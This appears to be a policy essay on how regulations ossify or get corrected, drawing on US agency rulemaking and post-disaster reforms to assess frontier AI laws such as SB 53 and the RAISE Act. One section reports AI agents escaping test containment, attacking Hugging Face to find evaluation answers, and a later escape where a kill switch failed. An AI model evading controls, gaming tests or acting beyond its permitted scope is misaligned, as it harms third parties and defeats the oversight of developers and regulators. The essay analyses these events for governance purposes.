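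Richard Pierce, another law professor, argued that the agency won't write many rules if each one takes five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, and then has only a 50 percent chance of surviving in court.

The thesis has two opposite implications for lock-in. An agency that needs eight years to issue its first AI rule is unlikely to write an immature idea into law. But if it does issue a bad rule, it may need another eight years to replace it. Most of the research measures how long agencies take to finish a rule, and there is much less evidence on how long a faulty rule stays in force before anyone proposes to change it.

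### How long rules take

In 2012, Yackee and Yackee tested the ossification thesis with 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They chose Interior because its four main rule-writing agencies existed throughout the period and dealt with subjects as different as mining, grazing and endangered species. They compared proposals from before and after the end of 1975, about when ossification was supposed to have begun.

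| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | About 89% | About 88% |
| Rules finished within about 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule, with its explanation | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Excluding the early 1950s, when the department mostly ignored the procedure, it issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period. It also did not noticeably turn to informal substitutes. Only 17 rules in the sample took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee therefore judged the evidence of serious or widespread ossification "mixed and relatively weak".

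Yackee and Yackee still find a large slowdown in their own figures. The share of rules unfinished after a year rose from about 10 percent to about 35 percent. But they suggest that the public got fuller explanations in return. In a typical rule from 1959, the Park Service said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", while in a 1986 rule on signs and structures in a Washington park, it answered critics in nearly 6,000 words.

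*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study of every active federal agency, used data from 1983 to 2006 and found that most rules took well under two years from proposal to completion. The law professor Cary Coglianese, who discusses the study in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness*, says it covers 14,495 rules but dates them from 1988. Rules that went through White House review were finished sooner than similar rules that did not. The review seemed to add delay only for the minority of rules that had already taken about 21 months.

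White House review does not necessarily make agencies faster. Agencies may work harder on the rules that the White House cares about, as Yackee and Yackee suggest. An older study of 150 EPA rules, which Coglianese (2008) describes, found no effect in two of its three statistical models. In the third, each day of review was associated with two extra days between proposal and final rule. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) adds that the White House can cause delay before the formal review, by intervening behind the scenes or making agencies prepare defensively, and nobody has data on that.

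### Pierce's reply

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, argued that Yackee and Yackee had measured the wrong part of the process for the wrong rules. They counted time from when an agency published its proposal, but courts expect a proposal to be nearly complete, so much of the work comes earlier. He cited a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in which the agency spent an average of four years preparing the proposal and another year and a half finishing the rule. Applying the same ratio to the Interior Department, he calculated that a rule that took two years after its proposal would have taken more than seven in total.

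Pierce is right about the missing years, but his calculation is unconvincing. An emission standard for a whole industry needs engineering data from many factories, and most of Interior's rules probably needed far less preparation.

His objection to the sample is more important. He concedes that most rules are uncontroversial and that agencies can issue them quickly. He says ossification affects only high-stakes rules, roughly those the White House calls "economically significant" because they affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. There are only about a hundred of these each year, so an average over thousands of rules would hide the effect on them.

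Pierce also rejects 1975 as the dividing line, because courts began to burden agencies before then and the Supreme Court removed some of those burdens in 1973 and 1978. He would prefer to compare rules from before and after 1906, when Congress first imposed compulsory procedures on an agency. But the government and the economy changed in so many other ways over that period that the comparison could hardly isolate the effect of the courts.

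The evidence on high-stakes rules is thin and mixed. Pierce admits that nobody had systematically studied them. Johnson (2008), in *Ossification's Demise*, examined EPA rules issued from 2001 to 2005 and found that the agency generally finished them within one and a half to two years. Rules under the strictest requirements did not take much longer than the rest. But opponents challenged 75 percent of the economically significant rules in court. Johnson warns that the EPA might look fast because it had stopped attempting its most contentious rules, which would not appear in any data.

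Agencies can also be quick when their political leaders want a rule. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts 61 major final rules between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012 under two new laws, the Dodd-Frank Act on finance and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. But in a 2014 summary of his reply, Pierce notes that agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines, and that the US road safety regulator took twenty years to issue a rule on one well-known hazard. Procedure probably does not slow ordinary rules enough to matter. It does give opponents of contentious rules many chances to delay them, and the outcome in those cases depends heavily on how much the administration wants the rule.

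### What happens once a rule is in force

The best evidence on corrections comes from *Dynamic Rulemaking*, which McGarity himself co-wrote with Wagner, West and others. *Dynamic Rulemaking* looked for every later revision of 183 rules from four regulatory programmes at the EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

| Programme | Original rules | Revised at least once |
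|---|---|---|
| EPA limits on toxic air pollution | 81 | 67 (83%) |
| EPA requirements to test chemicals | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| OSHA workplace safety standards | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| FCC broadcasting rules | 41 | 23 (56%) |
| All four | 183 | 133 (73%) |

The agencies made 462 revisions, about two and a half for each original rule. Wagner and colleagues conclude that revisions are "the rule rather than the exception", at least in these programmes. They chose the four programmes for their differences rather than at random, and they caution against applying the results to an agency such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

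A revision can be as small as OSHA's change of "of" to "or" in a table heading. Another revision, almost as small in wording, changed "should" to "shall" and so made a voluntary precaution on certain concrete building work compulsory. OSHA called the original wording a technical error. At the other extreme, the agency made 189 changes to a single rule over the years, in revisions that ran to 361 pages.

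The count also leaves out how long each fault had lasted, so it shows that agencies can reopen rules but not that they do so in time. If the average rule had been in force for twenty years, for example, two and a half revisions would mean one every eight years. That might be often enough for a broadcasting rule but far too slow for a test of AI models.

Only about a third of the revisions went through notice and comment. For another quarter, the agencies heard from outsiders in other ways, such as through petitions or objections after publication. Many changes were too minor to need a consultation, but some were not. The EPA once exempted a category of solvent-cleaning machines from a federal permit programme without first asking for comments. It also revised its testing rule for a group of chemicals called fluoroalkenes five times in six years, again without asking for comments. Each change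 looked minor, but Wagner and colleagues think the combined effect was significant.

Agencies most often presented a change as their own idea. The next most common reasons were pressure from interest groups and formal petitions, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that interest groups also influenced many of the changes that agencies described as their own. Elections seem to have mattered less. OSHA's revisions did not increase in the two years after a new president took office, which suggests that routine repairs continue alongside the reversals that critics of instability complain about.

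This record fits poorly with a general version of Ball's fear that governments add burdens easily and seldom remove them. Companies that found a detail unworkable often got it changed. The people a rule protects had fewer chances to object to changes, particularly when the agency did not announce them in advance. Wagner and colleagues worry that informal revision favours well-organised groups, as lobbying does in legislatures.

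### Voluntary standards that became law

The adoption of OSHA's first standards closely resembles what people fear for AI safety frameworks. When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it told the agency to turn existing voluntary standards into law quickly, without the usual procedure. Wagner and colleagues note that OSHA adopted the standards in a hurry and that they did not reflect its independent judgement.

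They included limits on workers' exposure to several hundred chemicals. Most of the numbers came from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. The association kept updating its list, but the legal limits did not change with it. In 1989 OSHA tried to update them through a single rule that tightened or added limits for 376 substances. A federal appeals court threw the rule out in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the old limit left a significant risk and that industry could meet the new one.

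The old limits came back into force, and most of them still apply. OSHA says that many are out of date, and it publishes stricter voluntary limits beside its own. This meets the usual definition of lock-in, since the agency knows of better limits and a legal obstacle stops it from adopting them all at once. It is less certain that every old limit would pass the remediability test, because the health gain and the cost to employers differ for each chemical. But the court required OSHA to meet a similar test for each of several hundred chemicals, and that burden of proof kept old limits in place even where the case for changing them was strong.

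OSHA replaced some of the voluntary standards it had adopted. Nearly all the OSHA rules that Wagner and colleagues found had been revised were ones that had already replaced the hurried originals. Early codification therefore did not make every rule permanent, but it gave weak rules a legal advantage over better ones, and OSHA overcame that advantage only where it had the resources to write replacements.

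### Reviews on a schedule

Retrospective review, in which an agency examines a rule already in force to decide whether to keep, change or repeal it, is supposed to catch the faults that nobody complains about. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that both parties have called for more of it. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required it since 1980 for rules that significantly affect many small businesses or small local governments. Every ten years, the agency must consider:

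- whether anyone still needs the rule
- what complaints it has received
- how complex the rule is
- whether it overlaps with other rules
- how far technology and other conditions have changed.

Under Section 610's ten-year review schedule, a 2016 rule on language models would have come up for its first review in 2026, nine years after engineers invented the basic design of today's models. Section 610 might not apply to a federal rule like SB 53, because a rule aimed at the largest developers burdens few small businesses.

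Every president since Jimmy Carter has also ordered agencies to review their existing rules, but more than 99 percent of the revisions that Wagner and colleagues studied had nothing to do with a formal review. An agency that carried out a review for the White House would normally want credit for it, so the lack of any mention of one is fairly good evidence that a review didn't prompt the revision.

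Other studies of formal reviews have found more mixed results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2007 that compulsory reviews usually led to no change, while voluntary ones led to changes more often. In 2014 it found that more than 90% of 246 reviews completed under President Obama's orders had led an agency to revise, clarify or remove text. The difference probably arose because Obama let agencies propose which rules to review, and they proposed ones they already wanted to change. Compulsory reviews also cover rules that work well, so leaving a rule unchanged is not necessarily a failure.

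The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, addressed this problem in 2014. It cited the criticism that leaving each agency to reassess its own rules "provides few incentives" for serious analysis, and it recommended that agencies plan the later review while writing the rule, including which data to collect. This advice would suit AI rules well. For instance, a regulator that requires a biology test could state in advance what pass rate among models would show that the test was no longer useful.

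### The deregulatory orders since 2025

New presidents often try to stop their predecessor's unfinished rules. President George W. Bush's chief of staff, for example, ordered a freeze within hours of the 2001 inauguration. President Trump has gone much further in his second term by also targeting existing rules. In January 2025 he told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. In February he gave them 60 days to review all their rules for any that were unlawful or too burdensome. In April he told them to repeal rules that conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions, without notice and comment where they could claim good cause. He also told several energy and environmental agencies that month to add expiry dates to many of their rules.

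The White House reported 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1. But this count gives a deleted form the same weight as a cancelled safety standard, and it includes many actions other than full repeals.

Large repeals have mostly still gone through the usual procedure. In the summer of 2025 the EPA proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its limits on emissions from cars. It completed the repeal in February 2026, little more than six months later, and opponents sued at once. A determined administration can therefore reverse even a very contentious decision quickly, though the courts may later overturn the reversal. Trump's first administration lost more than three-quarters of the lawsuits over its agencies' actions, by New York University researchers'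 count, often because officials had skipped a step or explained their decisions badly.

Congress can cancel a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act, with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. It first did so in 2001, against an OSHA rule to prevent injuries from repetitive work. Once a rule is cancelled, the agency cannot issue one that is substantially the same unless Congress passes a new law authorizing it. This can create another kind of lock-in, because the restriction remains even if later evidence shows that the rule was needed.

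The orders show that agencies can remove rules quickly, but are weak evidence that agencies can correct them. Replacing a rule requires the same defensible argument against the old one as repealing it, plus evidence for the new rule and staff to write it and defend it in court. If an AI rule turned out to require the wrong measurement, an administration in a hurry would find it easier to drop the requirement than to improve it.

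### What carries over to frontier AI

There are hardly any federal rules on frontier AI that could harden. The federal measures so far have been executive orders, export controls and a voluntary testing programme, none of which has to go through notice and comment. Officials can correct such measures quickly, but they give outsiders little of the explanation that the Interior Department added to its rules as they came to take longer to make.

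This would change if Congress gave an agency power to write binding rules for frontier developers. A rule that could hold back a major release would probably count as economically significant, so Pierce's contentious cases are a better guide than the average rule. If replacing such a rule took five and a half years, the average for the EPA's rules on toxic air pollution, and each version suited the technology for 12 months, then by the earlier formula the rule would be out of date about 85 percent of the time. If replacing it took about 200 days, the most a typical Interior rule took before 1976, the share would be around 35 percent. Neither figure includes the time needed to notice that the rule no longer suits the technology.

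Some parts of an AI rule would change faster than others. The EPA's chemical testing programme may be the closest parallel to compulsory tests of AI models, because it required companies to run particular tests on particular products. The EPA revised all 21 of the programme's testing rules, and nearly three-quarters of the revisions recorded agreements with manufacturers. The agency often published only the words that had changed. In one notice, it approved nitrogen as a control gas and a treatment time of 18 to 19 hours, without giving the old requirements or the reasons for changing them.

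A federal test for dangerous AI abilities could develop in the same way. Developers would ask for adjustments and the agency would often agree, so the test would not become rigid. But an outsider might not be able to tell whether a new prompt or time limit made the test more accurate or easier to pass.

OSHA and the FCC explained their revisions much more clearly. Wagner and colleagues suggest this is because organised groups on opposing sides were watching. Labour unions, for instance, went to court over two of the three OSHA rules Wagner and colleagues examined in detail, which led to further revisions. A federal AI regulator would face similar scrutiny only if it published its amendments and opposing groups had enough technical staff to read them. Publication may be difficult if the tests are classified.

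## Whether accidents force a change of entrenched rules

People who doubt that bad rules last also argue that even if lobbying, review dates and update clauses all fail to change a bad rule, nobody can defend it after an accident exposes it. This argument matters most for weak rules, which companies have little reason to tighten. History partly supports it. Accidents have led to some very fast and strict laws, but they have more often added to the existing design than replaced it. Most replacements happened where somebody had already prepared an alternative.

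### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how large policy changes happen in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A large change becomes likely when people he called "policy entrepreneurs" join the three during a "policy window", which a crisis or a new administration may open for a short time. Many of these entrepreneurs have had the same proposal for years and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

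In this account, an accident supplies only the problem. According to reading notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon also found transport policy more sensitive to crises than health policy, and thought powerful symbols mostly reinforced concerns people already had.

Birkland's *After Disaster* tested part of this question on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls them "focusing events" because they suddenly draw the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he relates that attention to media coverage, deaths and damage, and the scope of the disaster. But attention did not reliably lead to new policy. He knew of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much as earthquakes such as Northridge had. He attributes this partly to engineers and seismologists, who formed an organised group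 that pressed for better building codes after each earthquake, while hurricanes had no equally active group.

### Policy Shock

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, contains ten case studies of how rich democracies responded to disasters in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, more disclosure, reorganised agencies and tighter standards.

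In the closing chapter of *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) do not claim that crises always lead to regulation. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change, while the Acid Rain Program of 1990 came without any crisis. They also chose cases in which some change typically followed. Their book is therefore good evidence of how accidents change rules, but not of how often they do, which is what the sceptics need to know.

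Two of the editors previewed the project in talks in Paris. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) listed conditions that make significant rather than cosmetic change more likely: the government has already invested in a reform that others blocked, the harm is severe and has clear villains and victims, the public thinks it could happen to them, and several similar events follow one another. The process often takes a decade or more. In *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014) listed eight kinds of response, from replacing officials to funding research. Repealing the old rule is not among them, though reorganising an agency can come close.

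Responses to the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011 show that an accident by itself does little to determine how rules change. Germany decided to close all its reactors. It had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had postponed the closures only months before the accident, so its government had a replacement policy to return to. France kept its reactors and added emergency equipment. In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent one.

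Finance has a closer parallel to safety frameworks. Before the 2008 crash, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were, and so how much capital they needed. The Basel III agreement of 2010 raised capital requirements but still let banks use those models. Regulators did not agree on a general limit on how far a bank's model could reduce its requirement until December 2017, nine years after the crash.

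### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A 1938 law required American companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but only a few in the United States, where the company had given it to doctors as an experimental drug.

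Most Americans learned how close the country had come to approving thalidomide from a Washington Post story on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed a new drug law 87 days later, after both chambers of Congress had passed it unanimously. Companies now had to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before they could sell a drug if the agency didn't object in time. They also had to prove through controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. The law also required patients' consent in drug trials, with some exceptions.

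This accident led Congress to replace the old design with one that reversed who had to act before a drug could go on sale. But Senator Estes Kefauver had started work on the replacement before the scandal, holding hearings on the drug industry from 1959 and introducing his bill in April 1961. He cared most about high prices, and Congress dropped his plan to weaken drug patents. Even the new requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

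The replacement was also slow to reach old products. The FDA had to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. Others blamed much of the fall on different causes. A reform that follows an accident can also become entrenched. Congress has since created faster routes to approval, but the basic requirement is more than sixty years old.

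### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The agency that regulated offshore safety also collected the government's oil revenue, which gave it a reason to keep production going. The Interior Department had separated the two jobs by October 2011.

Within six months of the accident, officials required every offshore operator to write and follow its own safety and environmental management programme. They took the content from a voluntary practice of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and had already proposed making part of it compulsory in 2009. They added independent audits in 2013. New rules for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency, were not final until April 2016.

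Congress did much less. The House passed a broad bill on offshore drilling in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2012 law sent most of the pollution fines to the Gulf states without changing how companies drill.

President Trump ordered a review of the blowout rule in 2017, and his administration loosened it in May 2019. Among other changes, officials stopped requiring the government to approve the outside firms that check equipment. They said they left about four-fifths of the provisions unchanged. The Biden administration restored some of the stricter requirements in August 2023.

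The accident added to the old design and reorganised the agency, but it barely changed the statutes that govern drilling safety. In 2014 Balleisen wondered whether the change had been limited or cosmetic. That looks a little harsh, since most of the rule on blowout preventers outlasted the administration that wrote it. The management programmes are the most instructive part for AI because each one, like a safety framework, is a document that a company writes about itself, and the disaster turned it from a voluntary practice into a legal duty.

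### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the checking of MCAS to Boeing employees authorised to act on the agency's behalf. Twenty-four days before the first crash, President Trump had signed a law requiring the FAA to make fuller use of such delegation.

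After the crashes, Congress kept delegation and added controls. An act passed in December 2020, about 26 months after the first crash, requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it and penalizes companies that pressure those employees. Before delegating work on critical systems, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The crashes therefore led to additions to the old design rather than its replacement, in large part because of cost. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself. If he was right, full replacement might fail the remediability test. But he was defending his own agency's system, and taking back only the most critical work would have cost less.

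Pressure to relax the controls came soon. The 2020 act gave manufacturers two years to get new airliners certified before a stricter standard for cockpit alerts applied. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them in December 2022 in return for other safety improvements across the fleet. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a manufacturing fault, whereas the 2020 act had mostly dealt with design. The FAA limited Boeing's production, but in September 2025 it let the company resume issuing some of the safety certificates for finished aircraft that the agency had been issuing itself since 2019.

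### Rules that fit the last accident

These cases support the objection that crises mostly add rules, and that the new rules suit the latest accident. *Don't Call It a Failure* describes financial regulation as a set of regimes that governments enacted chiefly after each crisis, and notes that crises keep occurring. The American drug law of 1938 was a response to a poisonous medicine that killed about a hundred people in 1937.

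A rule made in response to one disaster can make the next one worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that intruders could not break down. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises a related finding that the turn to "homeland security" after 2001 drew attention away from natural hazards and helped erode the government's ability to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005.

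Britain's response to the Piper Alpha disaster is a good counterexample. The fire on that North Sea platform killed 167 men in July 1988. At the time, regulations specified in detail what equipment operators had to have. A public inquiry took two years and recommended that each operator instead make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its platform was acceptably safe. Parliament and ministers moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the energy department, and new regulations in 1992 required operators to have a safety case that the new regulator accepted. Chemical plants on land already had to write similar reports, so the inquiry did not have to invent its alternative in a hurry. This history fits the recommendation in *Policy Shock* for permanent expert bodies that investigate crises, so that reform does not depend on whichever ideas happen to be available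 when change becomes possible.

Accidents would not be a good way to correct rules even if the response to them were perfect, because a weak rule stays in place until one happens. Suppose a weak rule suits the technology for 12 months, and each year after that there is a 20 percent chance of an accident that exposes it. The average wait for the accident is five years. If the repair then takes 26 months, as it did after the first 737 MAX crash, the rule is out of date for 86 months in every 98, or 88 percent of the time. Moving as fast as Congress did in 1962 would reduce that only to 84 percent, because most of the delay comes before the accident.

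Small accidents come sooner than large ones, but they attract less attention. Birkland's work implies that the accidents people could learn from with the least harm are the least likely to force a change in the rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. The figures come from California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation and had got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and nobody seems to have been hurt. That summer Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had attacked three organisations during testing.

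The break-in exposed a weakness in safety frameworks, which mostly tie safeguards to a model's release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for Californian and European law, covered released models, and internal models only "in some cases". The July models caused the damage before release, while OpenAI was finding out how dangerous they were.

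**Company policy** changed first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, says that immediately after the break-in the company halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Its new monitoring system continuously checks a model's internal activity and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot tell within another 30 minutes whether the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the run.

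These measures were substantial, as OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power it monitors. But they did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters that kept it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), and OpenAI paused its most advanced training again. The rules it published in November correspond closely to that incident. Training now happens offline, and a halt order must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

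OpenAI also moved towards a different design. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases a goal it was still working towards. Requiring the argument for safety before training, instead of before release, would address the weakness exposed in July. But in Britain's offshore system a regulator has to accept the safety case, while OpenAI would so far be writing one for itself.

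The effect on other developers was uneven. Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Three months later, however, it paused general releases of new advanced models.

Enforcement has moved more slowly, and mostly under laws that predate the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of stonewalling. No court has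 yet tested these allegations.

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, OpenAI would owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company its size. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. More importantly, Bonta is asking for a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. The order could be stricter than anything in SB 53, but it would bind only OpenAI.

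The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, just after the break-in. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still "assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

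The Commission may find that the AI Act does not cover the incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act extends. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. If a court rejected that argument, the escapes would have shown that the exemption is too wide, and lawmakers would have to amend the Act to narrow it.

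Law has changed least. President Trump's June order came before the break-in, the September accord between the White House and six companies is voluntary, and Newsom's September order to state agencies cannot amend SB 53. No legislature seems to have changed frontier developers' legal duties in response to the break-in. That is weak evidence of lock-in, because less than five months have passed. The 737 MAX law took more than two years, and California's and New York's legislatures return to ordinary business only in January.

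Most of the proposals in circulation are also old, as Kingdon would have predicted. The "kill switch" in Newsom's order comes from SB 1047. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer used Kingdon's phrase in the title of *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities, but OpenAI had already published a blueprint for a federal law three months earlier. Such rules might be much stronger than SB 53. But if Congress bases them on the developers' own frameworks, the accident will have entrenched the existing design, as Deepwater Horizon entrenched the oil industry's management programmes.

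In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Leicht argued that safety advocates tried to pass binding rules too early, before AI had done much visible harm. He thought they should have focused on building expert public institutions whose advice would be influential at the next chance to make policy. He admitted that this assumed some warning before the worst accidents. The break-in was such a warning, but the institutions were only partly ready. The public accounts came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, and California needed a subpoena to investigate. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates American air crashes.

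SB 53 is a small, clear test of whether this accident can lead legislators to correct a statute. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents that OpenAI reportedly acknowledged may therefore not have to be reported. Legislators could require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment, which would add little work for developers because they already investigate such escapes. If California leaves the definition unchanged through its 2027 session, despite a known gap and an easy fix, the sceptics will find it harder to argue that accidents lead legislators to fix weak rules.

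## Which parts of a framework are hardest to change

California could fix SB 53's definition of a safety incident by rewriting a few sentences, and the change would have some support. Senator Wiener considers it a mistake that the state ended up with a narrower law, which did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

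Other parts of the law would be harder to change. From one bill to the next, American legislators have changed the fines, deadlines and public body in charge, but kept the duty to write a framework and the threshold of 10^26 operations. The duty still makes sense, but the threshold already misses many of the models legislators wanted to cover.

### What changed and what stayed

A law built on safety frameworks has roughly six layers. The outermost is the duty to write, publish and follow a framework. The next two are the numerical thresholds that determine which models and companies the duty covers, and the definitions of what counts as a catastrophe. The inner layers are the specific tests and safeguards, the deadlines and penalties, and the body in charge.

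| Layer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Write, publish and follow a framework | Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Same as SB 53 | Adopt a framework, or prove compliance another way |
| Training trigger | 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
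| Other coverage tests | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Computing costs over $100 million; distilled models included | Same as SB 53 | The Commission can add models one by one |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 people or over $1 billion | At least 100 people or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | "Systemic risk", with no figures |
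| Tests and safeguards | Shutdown ability, yearly audits, limits on release | Developer's choice | Limits on release; otherwise developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice, within steps set by the Code |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Depends on severity |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
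| Body in charge | New Board of Frontier Models; Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Attorney General; homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |

*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' framework and model-report duties as identical. New York copied most of California's other rules but kept its own 72-hour reporting deadline. This difference adds little burden for developers, because a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both states.

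The body in charge was easy to change on paper, but changing it may become harder. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with New York's new office every two years and pay a share of its costs. Once the office has staff, a steady income and its own regulations, its officials will have a reason to resist changes that threaten these.

Most of these changes came before anyone had to comply, and the drafters borrowed from one another. An entry may have stayed the same because nobody tried to change it. Companies had good reason to fight a $30 million fine but much less to fight the duty to publish a framework, since the largest companies already had one. The compute threshold is a better test of resistance to change because people have criticised it from several sides.

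### What the compute threshold counts

The threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares these operations to the movements of beads on an abacus. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while ten thousand such chips working together would need just under four months.

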